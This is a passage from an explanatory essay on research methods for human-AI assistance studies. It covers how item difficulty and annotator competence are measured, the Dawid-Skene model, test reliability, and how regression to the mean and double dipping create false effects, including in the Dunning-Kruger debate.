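Low agreement also hides differences in skill. The radiologists beat Google's Gemini 3 at spotting medical devices such as tubes by 98% to 72% on the unanimous images, but only by 67% to 62% on the images with a three-to-two vote. AI assistance that improved people's judgement could seem to have almost no effect on those divided images, because their answer key is close to random.

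Agreement is how often experts' answers match one another, while success is how often they match the answer key. The two are nearly the same when the key is a majority vote of similar experts. They can differ completely when the key comes from another source, such as a textbook or a laboratory test. The table shows four experts' answers to a question whose key is A.

| Answers | Success | Agreement | Possible explanations |
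|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 100% | 100% | Easy question |
| A, A, B, B | 50% | 50% | Moderately hard question, or two defensible answers |
| B, B, B, B | 0% | 100% | Wrong key, or a mistake that experts share |
| B, C, D, E | 0% | 25% | Very hard or unclear question, or experts from the wrong field |

Agreement among the experts can separate the last two rows, which success rates alone can't do. But it doesn't show whether four experts who all choose B are right. The answer key may be wrong, or all four may have fallen for a misleading detail, like the drowsy patient in the licensing exam.

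A small number of votes also exaggerates agreement. With two possible answers and five voters, at least three must agree, so observed agreement can't fall below 60%. If radiologists in general are evenly split on an image, agreement in panels of five will average 69%, and about 6% of the panels will be unanimous.

### Hard for whom?

Even on sound questions with correct answer keys, success rates can differ widely between groups. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed programming exams from an introductory university course. In autumn 2021, domestic and international students took separate exams with largely the same problems. The average pass rate per problem was 69.0% for the 156 domestic students and 37.7% for the 34 international students. Under the 40% and 70% thresholds that Gor and colleagues used, a typical problem would be medium for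 the domestic students and hard for the international students.

The problems don't seem to explain the gap. An AI model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the international paper averaged 2.50, slightly easier than the domestic paper's 2.67. The next year both papers averaged 2.83, but the pass rates were 0.647 and 0.302. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the groups of students, but their data don't show which differences mattered. Part of the gap came from students not attempting problems, which happened 19% of the time in the domestic group in 2021 and 48% in the international group.

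The same thing can happen within a single pool of experts. Suppose that a quarter of the doctors in a study are cardiologists, and that a cardiologist has a 90% chance of answering a heart question correctly, while any other doctor has a 30% chance. The true success probability for the whole pool is 45%. If the researchers pick four doctors at random, there is a 32% chance that none is a cardiologist. Four non-cardiologists will put the question in the worked example's hard band 65% of the time, compared with 0.4% for four cardiologists. Researchers can avoid this by recording each expert's field and sending questions only to people who work in it, but the resulting bands describe difficulty for specialists.

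## How are annotators split by competence?

Researchers cannot observe an annotator's true success probability, just as they cannot observe an item's, so they have to infer competence from evidence such as credentials, self-described expertise, test results, or the annotator's answers in the study. Different kinds of evidence often identify different people as good at a task.

### Credentials, experience and reputation

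Credentials are easy to collect, but how well they predict accuracy depends on how closely they match the task. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) asked 481 clinicians in Germany whether each of 30 photographs showed maceration, a softening of the skin around a wound caused by prolonged moisture. Clinicians with a formal qualification in dermatology or wound care were right 85.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the others.

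Clinicians with more than five years of experience were also more accurate, at 80.4% compared with 73.1% for the rest. But when Kücking and colleagues estimated the influence of all the characteristics together, years of work had no detectable effect, while the qualification still added 8.3 points. Experienced clinicians may have done better because more of them were qualified or confident, or because people improve in their first few years and then level off, a pattern that would mostly not show up in a straight-line model. Together, the characteristics explained only 24% of the variation in accuracy.

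Reputation among colleagues looks like a poor guide to accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The specialists rated how well each of their colleagues would answer factual questions about their field. The ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84), but had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. However, each specialist answered only five to ten questions, too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. Title, age and employer also made no clear difference to accuracy in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a natural resource management study with 76 participants.

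Even a credential that predicts accuracy may not predict who benefits from AI, a question that researchers have tested on radiologists.

### Self-declared expertise

Online recruitment services let researchers filter participants by the skills they list in their profiles. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how well such a filter works. Seventy-three people each classified the word "they" in 48 Reddit comments as plural, as singular for no one in particular ("any expert worth their salt"), or as singular for a specific person. The 41 Prolific crowdworkers who had listed "English language" as an area of expertise were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the 25 who had not. A third group, local students with good results in linguistics courses, was right 80.8% of the time.

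Hartmann suspects that the crowdworkers didn't read "English language" as meaning linguistics. That seems likely, since all of them were native speakers and could reasonably claim the skill. There were only seven students, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. So the study gives good reason to distrust the profile filter, but only weak evidence that choosing people by their course results works better.

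People can sometimes judge their own competence when the question is specific. Kücking and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their confidence in detecting maceration on a ten-point scale. The more confident group was right 84.2% of the time and the less confident group 75.4%. Each extra point of confidence was still associated with 1.5 percentage points higher accuracy after adjusting for qualifications and experience.

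### Qualifying tests and known answers

A separate test measures performance directly and keeps the study's own answers out of the grouping. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, gave 33 crowdworkers a test of ten items that are not in the benchmark, and 24 passed by getting at least eight right. Each item required them to confirm or reject a proposed risk label for a conversation, so someone guessing at random would pass about 5% of the time. Short tests like this often misclassify annotators whose skill is near the pass mark. An annotator with a 70% chance of getting each item right would pass 38% of the time, and one with an 85% chance would fail 18% of the time.

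Some tests are much stricter. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, 5,297 crowdworkers finished a 21-task exam and only 1,138 got the required 18 right. *Xpertbench* (2026) required its experts to have at least three years of practical experience, pass an exam in their field, and complete a piece of trial work that a senior annotator approved. Strict screening raises the average quality of the annotators, but it leaves a more uniform group that is harder to divide into stronger and weaker annotators. A test given before the study also can't detect improvement during it.

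Researchers can instead mix items with known answers into the ordinary work, without telling annotators which ones they are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known items should be the square root of the number of answers the person gives, or 10 in 100. The rule comes from tasks such as guessing the price of a product, and 10 items are far too few to rank people by skill. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) points out that an error rate of one third on a handful of known items may be due to one unlucky answer. Crowdworkers also start to recognise the known items if the pool is small.

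Many items with known answers test attention more than skill. In each set of 48 comments, Hartmann included four that annotators could classify only by opening the original Reddit thread. Hartmann removed anyone who scored below chance on those four, which with three categories means at most one correct answer. An attentive annotator with a 70% chance of classifying each one correctly would still fail 8% of the time.

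Online scores are harder to interpret now that annotators can use AI. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 34% of Prolific participants in one survey said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. An attention check may not catch them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check that the researchers meant to be easy, while two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, both passed. An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot can therefore end up in the high-skill group. In the unassisted arm of a human-AI study, that person's answers would also overstate how well people do without AI.

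### Scores on the study items

The study's own items provide many more answers than a short test, at no extra cost, and they measure exactly the skill in question. Hartmann used them to imitate a researcher who hires only good assistants, keeping the more accurate half of the students and self-declared experts who passed the attention check. These 20 people averaged 78.5% accuracy. Only two of the seven students remained after both steps, although the seven had averaged 80.8%, so the procedure probably excluded some good annotators.

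The 78.5% probably also overestimates how well those 20 people would do on new comments, because some of them were in the upper half through luck. Grouping people by their scores on a separate task, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did with their consultants, avoids this problem.

### Agreement with other annotators

Sometimes there is no answer key, and researchers have only the annotators' answers. They can still compare annotators by how often each one agrees with the others. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when this is justified for yes-or-no questions. If one person is right with probability p, another with probability q, and their errors are independent, they give the same answer with probability

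pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. If q is 70%, an annotator who is right 80% of the time will agree with this person on 62% of the items, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. If q is 40%, the better annotator agrees less often than the worse one, on 44% of the items compared with 48%.

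Most groups are right more often than not, and then the method works quite well. Kurvers and colleagues found a correlation between agreement and accuracy of 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, and 0.84 for 90 people forecasting political events. But high agreement did not go with high accuracy on the cases where the majority was wrong, which are often the cases where a researcher most wants to find the people who know better.

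### The Dawid-Skene model

Simple agreement gives careless colleagues' opinions the same weight as everyone else's. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a better method for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their model estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together.

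The program starts by guessing the true labels, usually from the majority vote on each item. It then treats these guesses as correct and calculates how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label. A doctor might say "ill" for 90% of the patients guessed to be ill and 20% of those guessed to be healthy. These rates show which way a person errs as well as how often. The program also estimates how common each label is.

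Next, the program uses these rates to estimate the labels again. For each possible label, it multiplies how common the label is by each annotator's chance of giving their recorded answer if that label were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability of each label. The program then recalculates the error rates from the new labels and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm named in the title. Each annotator's competence is the final estimate of how often that person gives the true label.

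Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the labelling step. Label 1 applies to 20% of items and label 2 to the other 80%. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2, so a majority vote would choose 1. But the first annotator says 1 for 75% of the items that are truly 1 and also for 40% of those that are truly 2. For the second annotator the figures are 65% and 30%. The third says 2 for only 10% of the true 1s and for 80% of the true 2s. The products are

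label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Label 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, despite losing the vote. The first two annotators often choose label 1 by mistake, and the third rarely misses an item whose true label is 1.

The model does particularly well when annotators make more mistakes on one label than on another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports one such simulation, with three answers per item, in which the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another model, GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is, much as item response theory does but without an answer key.

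### Why shared mistakes look like skill

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label. When several annotators fall for the same misleading detail, this assumption fails and the model can overestimate their accuracy. Suppose three annotators answer 100 yes-or-no items. Two of them make the same mistake on 30 items, so their true accuracy is 70%, and the third gets every item right. The majority vote matches the pair's answers on every item, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100% and the third annotator's at 70%. The next round gives the third annotator less weight, and the labels stay the same.

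More annotators don't help if they share a weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI models and estimated that their votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, constructed a case with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty, even though its accuracy figure for each annotator is correct. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that such methods can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if a shared bias persists. Human experts with the same training and textbooks may well share mistakes too, though probably less than AI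 models trained on much of the same data do.

Using agreement to remove annotators makes the problem worse. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), five crowdworkers answered each task, and a model of the same general kind estimated their competence. The researchers deleted all the lowest-rated worker's answers and repeated this until agreement reached 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final average was 0.68. Removing people until the rest agree will nearly always produce high agreement, so the 0.68 is weak evidence that the remaining workers were right. In the example above, this procedure would remove the third annotator first.

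### How reliable is a score?

Even a score against a perfect answer key contains luck. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between people. If annotators' true accuracies have an average of p and a standard deviation of s, and each annotator answers m items, then approximately

reliability = s² / (s² + p(1 − p)/m)

The term p(1 − p)/m is the variance that chance adds to one person's score. Suppose average accuracy is 60%, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and everyone answers 20 items. The true variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, and chance adds 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. The reliability is 0.0064/0.0184, or about 0.35, so roughly two thirds of the variance in scores comes from chance.

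A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the reliability of a longer test. If the present test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). Researchers often aim for a reliability of 0.8. With r = 0.348, the unrounded figure for 20 items, k is 7.5, so each annotator would have to answer about 150 items.

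The table shows how this affects a median split, which divides annotators into a top half and a bottom half by score. Its figures are based on the assumption that true accuracies and chance errors both follow bell curves. For comparison, assigning annotators by coin toss would put 50% of them in the wrong half on average.

| Items per annotator | Reliability | Annotators in the wrong half |
|---|---|---|
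| 10 | 0.21 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.73 | 17% |
| 150 | 0.80 | 15% |

A test's reliability also depends on how much the annotators' true accuracies vary. If screening had narrowed that spread from 8 points to 4, the same 20 items would have a reliability of only 0.12.

Real tests also rank people imperfectly. *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* used a 30-question general knowledge test. Two people's scores on a random half of the questions correctly predicted which person would do better on the other half only 79% of the time.

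Unreliable scores also make real relationships harder to detect, because the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If expert status had a true correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, a test with a reliability of 0.35 would show a correlation of about 0.3, which is not statistically significant in groups of 13 to 25 people, the size Burgman and colleagues used. Nine of their twelve correlations pointed towards higher-status experts being more accurate. Their results are therefore compatible with a moderate link between status and accuracy.

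### What a median split discards

A median split treats everyone in the same half as equally skilled. For some comparisons, Kücking and colleagues split their clinicians at the median age of 40, which puts a 40-year-old with the 25-year-olds and a 41-year-old with the 60-year-olds. Their regression avoided this problem by keeping age as a number. If skill scores follow a bell curve, a median split cuts about 20% from their correlation with any outcome that rises steadily with skill. This makes the relationship as hard to detect as dropping more than a third of the annotators would.

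As with difficulty bands of equal size, the labels are relative, so "high-skill annotators" in two studies can differ greatly in skill. The two halves also differ more in score than in true accuracy. In the 20-item example, the top half would average about 71% and the bottom half about 49%, a gap of 22 points, but their true accuracies would differ by only about 7.5 points.

### When annotators answer different items

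Annotators' scores are comparable only if their items were equally hard. Suppose the average annotator gets 75% of one block of items right and 55% of another. An annotator who scores 70% on the easier block is below average and one who scores 65% on the harder block is above average, but a median split on raw scores could put the first in the top half and the second in the bottom half.

Random assignment does not fully solve this when each person answers few items. In the worked example, the items' true success probabilities have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If each expert answers a different random set of 20 items, the average difficulty of those sets has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is large compared with the true spread in skill of 8 points. The reliability formula already includes this variation as part of the luck in a score. Giving everyone the same items would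 remove that variation.

Something similar may have affected the pronoun study, in which annotators worked on four different blocks of comments. The best annotator, a student, scored 95.7%. One version of GPT-5 scored 87.0% on the comments this student classified and 93.1% on the full set. The student's comments were therefore probably harder than average, and the raw score may understate the student's skill. This is only a rough sign, because AI models and people don't always find the same items hard. A better check would use the comments that appeared in all four blocks, which would let a Rasch model estimate every annotator's skill on a single scale.

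## Why does using the same data twice produce an effect that is not there?

In the worked example, AI assistance has no effect on any item. But in the hard band, where at most one of the four unassisted answers was correct, experts were right 15.4% of the time alone and 32.7% of the time with the AI, so assistance seems to have more than doubled their success rate. In the easy band, where at least three unassisted answers were correct, assistance seems to have lowered the rate from 84.6% to 67.3%.

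Neither change is real, because the researchers used the unassisted answers both to sort the items and to measure how well experts do without help.

### How the false gain arises

Some items are in the hard band because they are hard. Others are of ordinary difficulty, but the four experts who answered them happened to do badly. Good luck is just as common, but it tends to move hard items out of the band, so the items left in it had more bad luck than good. The assisted answers come from other experts and were not used to sort the items, so their luck averages out. The assisted arm therefore shows the band's true success rate, while the unassisted arm's rate is too low.

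The table gives the results to expect from every 70 items.

| Unassisted answers correct | Items | Success rate alone | Expected success rate with AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10 | 0% | 25% | +25 points |
| 1 of 4 | 16 | 25% | 37.5% | +12.5 points |
| 2 of 4 | 18 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 16 | 75% | 62.5% | −12.5 points |
| 4 of 4 | 10 | 100% | 75% | −25 points |

The hard band consists of the 26 items in the first two rows. Of their 104 unassisted answers, 16 are correct (15.4%). Of their 104 assisted answers, about 34 should be correct (32.7%), an apparent gain of 17.3 points. The easy band shows an apparent loss of the same size. The average over all 70 items is 50% in both arms, so the overall estimate of no effect is correct, and the error appears only when the researchers look at the bands separately.

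Many readers would find the false result plausible, because the researchers could say that the AI supplies knowledge experts lack on hard items and distracts them on easy ones. The false gain can also hide real harm. If assistance actually lowered the success rate in the hard band by 10 points, the researchers would report a gain of about 7 points.

### The size of the false gain

The expected rates in the table follow from Bayes' rule, which combines what is known about items in general with the answers to a particular item. Before anyone answers, the relative frequency of each true success probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are both 2 in the worked example. If the true probability is p, the chance that k of n experts answer correctly is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives

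p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so

expected true probability = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The best estimate of an item's true probability of a correct answer adds four imaginary answers to the real ones, two right and two wrong. If all four experts failed an item, its expected true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

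The false gain is this expected probability minus the observed rate, k/n. Rearranging the terms gives

false gain = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × (average rate − observed rate)

where the average rate is a/(a + b), or 50%. With four experts, the fraction is 4/8, so an item's expected assisted rate is halfway between its observed rate and the average. The hard band's observed rate is 34.6 points below the average, and half of that is 17.3. A stricter definition of "hard" makes the error larger, because the selected items have more extreme observed rates. If the researchers kept only items that all four experts failed, the false gain would be 25 points.

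More experts per item make the fraction smaller. In the next table, a hard item is one with an observed rate of 25% or less. With four experts, this is the same definition as before.

| Experts per item in each arm | Hard band alone | Hard band with AI | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.4% | 32.7% | 17.3 points |
| 10 | 12.8% | 23.4% | 10.6 points |
| 20 | 16.0% | 21.7% | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 16.2% | 17.5% | 1.3 points |

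Even with 20 experts per item, far more than most studies can afford, the false gain is nearly 6 points, which would be worth reporting if it were real. Getting the error below one point would take about 130 experts per item.

Adding items doesn't reduce the false gain, because its size depends on the number of answers per item. A study with a million items and four experts per item would still show a gain of 17.3 points. The extra items would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in the hard band would run from about 14.5 to 20 points, and with 10,000 items from about 16.4 to 18.2. A significance test can't detect the problem, because it tests whether chance could have produced the gap between two fairly drawn sets of answers, and the sorting has biased one of the sets.

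### The same error with annotators

Grouping people by their unassisted scores has the same consequence. The annotators from the earlier reliability example can illustrate this. Their true accuracies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each annotator answers 20 items alone and another 20 with an AI that has no effect, and the researchers split the annotators at the median of their unassisted scores.

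Observed scores have a standard deviation of 13.6 points, and the lower half averages 49.2%, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. The scores have a reliability of only 0.35, so these annotators' true accuracy is on average only 35% as far below the mean, at 56.2%. They also score 56.2% on the next 20 items, so they appear to gain 7 points from the AI. The upper half falls from 70.8% to 63.8%, so it appears to lose 7 points.

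In general,

false gain = (1 − reliability) × (average score − group's observed score)

The formula for items is a special case, because the reliability of an item's observed rate in the worked example is n/(n + 4). Selecting a more extreme group increases the error for annotators too, and the bottom quarter of them would appear to gain about 11 points. With 100 items per person instead of 20, the false gain for the lower half would be only 2 points.

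If the AI really raised everyone's accuracy by 5 points, the researchers would measure a gain of 12 points for the weaker half and a loss of 2 for the stronger half. They might conclude that the tool closes the gap between people and that the best ones shouldn't use it, although it helps everyone equally.

The same effect occurs outside AI studies. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, written for researchers who run small trials of cell therapies, derives regression to the mean from the formula for a best-fitting line. When two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the predicted second score is r times as far from the average as the first. So unless the correlation is perfect, patients who start out unusually ill will on average look better at the next visit, even if the treatment does nothing.

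### Correlating the starting score with the change

Researchers sometimes skip grouping and calculate the correlation between each person's unassisted score and the change in their score with AI. This uses the unassisted score twice in the same way.

Write a person's unassisted score as T + E₁ and the assisted score as T + E₂, where T is true accuracy and the two errors are independent and equally variable. The AI has no effect, so T is the same in both. The change is E₂ − E₁. The unassisted score contains E₁ and the change contains −E₁, so the two have a negative covariance equal to minus the variance of one error. If that variance is e² and observed scores have variance s², the standard deviation of the change is √2 × e, and

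correlation = −e² / (s × √2 × e) = −e / (√2 × s)

Since e²/s² is the share of the variance that comes from chance, or 1 − reliability, this becomes

correlation = −√((1 − reliability)/2)

The correlation is −0.57 for the annotators above and −0.50 for the items in the worked example. Even a good test with a reliability of 0.8 gives −0.32. When the scores are pure noise, the correlation is −0.71. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) also derive this case in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. An ordinary significance test compares these correlations with zero. With 30 annotators and a true correlation of −0.57, the result would be significant about nine times in ten. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) also object to testing against zero in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*.

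Medical researchers have made this mistake when studying treatments. According to Chiolero and colleagues, many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that patients who started with the highest pressure improved most, and some researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis. Similarly, in brain research, *Individual differences in brain attention networks* reports twelve correlations between people's first scores on measures of attention and their later change. All were negative, and ten were between −0.41 and −0.78. The researchers note that regression to the mean could explain why people who began with poor control over their attention appeared to improve.

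*Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that expressing the change as a percentage of the starting value doesn't solve the problem. Using percentages can make the result look more dramatic. In the worked example, the hard band's false gain is 112% of its unassisted rate, while the easy band's false loss is 20%.

A negative correlation can still reflect something real. Goldsmith and colleagues defend the rule that most stroke patients regain a fixed share, around 70%, of the movement they could possibly regain. Critics had objected that the evidence came from correlating starting scores with change. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that if only chance were at work, patients' scores would be as spread out at the end as at the beginning. In recovery studies the spread usually shrinks a good deal, so the worst-affected patients do seem to catch up. Goldsmith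 and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling on the scale could also shrink the spread, since patients near the top have no room to improve.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this kind of error circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019), a guide in the journal *eLife*, describes it as using the same data to define what to test and then to test it. For example, a researcher might choose a region of the brain because it responded strongly in an experiment, and then use the same recordings to report how strongly it responds.

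The main example in Makin and Orban de Xivry's paper closely resembles the worked example here. Researchers record how fast a population of neurons fires before and after a manipulation, and find no overall difference. Some neurons sped up and others slowed down, so the researchers divide them by baseline activity. The low-activity group now shows an increase, the high-activity group shows a decrease, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant. But a neuron's measured activity varies from moment to moment, and the low group contains many neurons that happened to be recorded at a quiet moment. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that pure noise could produce the same result. Limits on the scale can add to the effect, because a neuron that is already silent cannot fire any less.

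They also describe the same error in the opposite direction. If researchers relate the change in activity to the activity measured after the manipulation, neurons that fired strongly by chance at the second measurement have both a high final value and a large increase. In the worked example, the correlation between an item's assisted success rate and the apparent effect is +0.50, so the AI would seem to help most on easy items. The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which arm's answers the researchers use to measure difficulty.

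Makin and Orban de Xivry consider selecting data justified when the results would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no effect. The worked example fails this test because, even if the AI had no effect, the unassisted answers that put an item in the hard band would also lower the rate that the researchers subtract.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known dispute over double dipping is about how well people judge their own competence. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 45 Cornell University students a 20-question test of logical reasoning and asked them to estimate their scores and their rank among their classmates. They divided the students into quarters by test score and plotted each quarter's average estimates beside its actual results.

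Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than only about 12% of the class, but they placed their scores at the 62nd. They got 9.6 questions right and thought they had got 14.2. Students in the top quarter scored at the 86th percentile and placed themselves at the 68th. They got 16.9 right and thought they had got 14.0. The humour and grammar tests gave similar results for rank.

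Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" of making mistakes and failing to notice them, because the knowledge needed to answer a question correctly is often the same knowledge needed to see that an answer is wrong. Noticing one's own mistakes is part of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. The pattern of errors in self-assessment became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and many people also use that name for the explanation.

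The researchers use each student's test score twice in the plot, to assign the student to a quarter and to compare with the student's estimate. Bad luck in guessing on a few questions lowers a student's score, which makes the student more likely to land in the bottom quarter and also makes the student appear more overconfident.

Luck on the test is only part of the problem, because regression to the mean also occurs when both measurements are exact but imperfectly correlated. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, cite Francis Galton's 1886 observation that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. This happens even if everyone's height is measured correctly. Similarly, if people have only a vague idea of their own ability, those who do very badly or very well will usually give estimates closer to the average.

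### Can regression explain the whole plot?

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and accepted that regression made some overestimation at the bottom almost inevitable. They argued that regression couldn't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would make the top and bottom quarters' errors about equal in size, and the bottom quarter's were much larger.

The argument fails if people in general think they are better than average. The Cornell students placed their logic scores at the 61st percentile on average, although the true average has to be about the 50th. Suppose their estimates contained no information about their scores, so that every quarter's average guess was 61. The bottom quarter would then overestimate its rank by 49 points, and the top quarter would underestimate its rank by 25. The actual errors were 50 and 18. General optimism and very poor self-knowledge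 at every skill level could therefore produce nearly the whole plot. Assuming poor self-knowledge is reasonable, since the students' estimates correlated with their scores at only 0.05 to 0.19.

Simulations confirm the point. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, Ackerman and colleagues drew similar plots from two sets of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19. Magnus and Peresetsky also argue that the limits of the scale explain the effect without any psychological cause. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has far more room to guess too low than too high. They fitted a model based on this idea to the predictions of 665 economics students in Moscow and report a near-perfect match. However, to match the data closely across the whole range, the model needs prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the gaps between the students' predictions and their grades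 had a standard deviation of only 13. The limits of the scale probably contribute to the pattern, but this study is weak evidence that they explain all of it.

Kruger and Dunning also had evidence that doesn't depend on the plot. Several weeks after the grammar test, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. In another experiment, a short lesson in logic helped weak students recognise how badly they had done. Luck on the first test can't easily explain either result. Both results suggest that less skilled people are worse at spotting errors, but they don't show how much of the gap in the plot this explains.

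### Measuring skill on separate questions

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, avoided using the same data twice and measured metacognition directly. They gave 151 university students and graduates visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing. The first 48 puzzles measured each person's skill. People then had to estimate their score on another 90, so luck on the first set could not create errors in their estimates for the second.

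Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. Skill had a correlation of −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score, so double dipping can't be the full explanation.

To test whether poor metacognition was responsible, the researchers asked people to rate their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles. Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but this was because they had less information about the puzzles. They used what they had as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than strong performers. In a statistical model that separated the possible causes, differences in performance produced the pattern, and differences in metacognition slightly reduced it.

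People overestimated their rank on average, and weak performers made the larger errors, as in 1999. But people underestimated their scores, estimating 62 on average when the true mean was 78, on a scale where 0 is chance performance and 100 is perfect, and here strong performers made the larger errors. This reversal strongly supports the statistical explanation. Regression combined with a general bias predicts it, because vague estimates cluster around whatever value people tend to guess, whereas a special lack of insight among weak performers does not predict it.

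### What the defenders reply

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) answers an earlier article by two of these critics. He cites a study by Feld and colleagues, who asked economics students to estimate their exam results but sorted them by their grades in previous courses. The effect shrank somewhat but did not disappear. It also remained in studies that corrected for unreliable test scores. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) agree with these findings in their response, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*. Both sides therefore accept that using one score twice exaggerates the pattern and that some of it remains without the reuse, but they disagree about why it remains.

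Dunning's best evidence for poor metacognition comes from a much larger study, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests online with about 3,500 people per test. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both, people combine prior beliefs about their ability with imperfect impressions of which answers they got right. In one model, everyone is equally likely to misjudge an answer, while in the other, people with lower scores are more likely to do so.

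The second model fitted better in both tests, by far more than chance could explain, but it reduced the squared prediction error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. In the best-fitting version for grammar, someone with no correct answers would misjudge 45% of their answers, and someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35%. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarter, the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable, so the famous plot can't show whether weak performers have less insight, even with thousands of participants.

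Smaller studies with newer methods have mostly failed to find the effect. These methods test, for example, whether self-estimates follow performance more closely among able people than among less able ones. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, compared 281 people's estimates of their intelligence with their test results. Dividing people into quarters showed a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer methods gave some support only for verbal intelligence. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, studied groups of 425 and 317 people. The older method showed the effect in every condition, but the newer ones did not consistently support it. These results don't contradict those of Jansen and colleagues, because by a rough calculation, samples of this size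 would detect a difference as slight as the one in the grammar test only about half the time, or less.

Dunning also gives examples that don't involve quarters. Of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of those 36 recognised this before seeing a video of their performance. This doesn't show that the failing students had less insight than the others, because if nearly every student expected to pass, nearly all of those who failed would be wrong. His example of compound interest is more convincing. People who believe that £100 at 5% interest grows by £5 every year confidently answer that it will be worth £200 after 20 years, when the correct figure is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that a mistaken rule like this can make people both wrong and sure of themselves.

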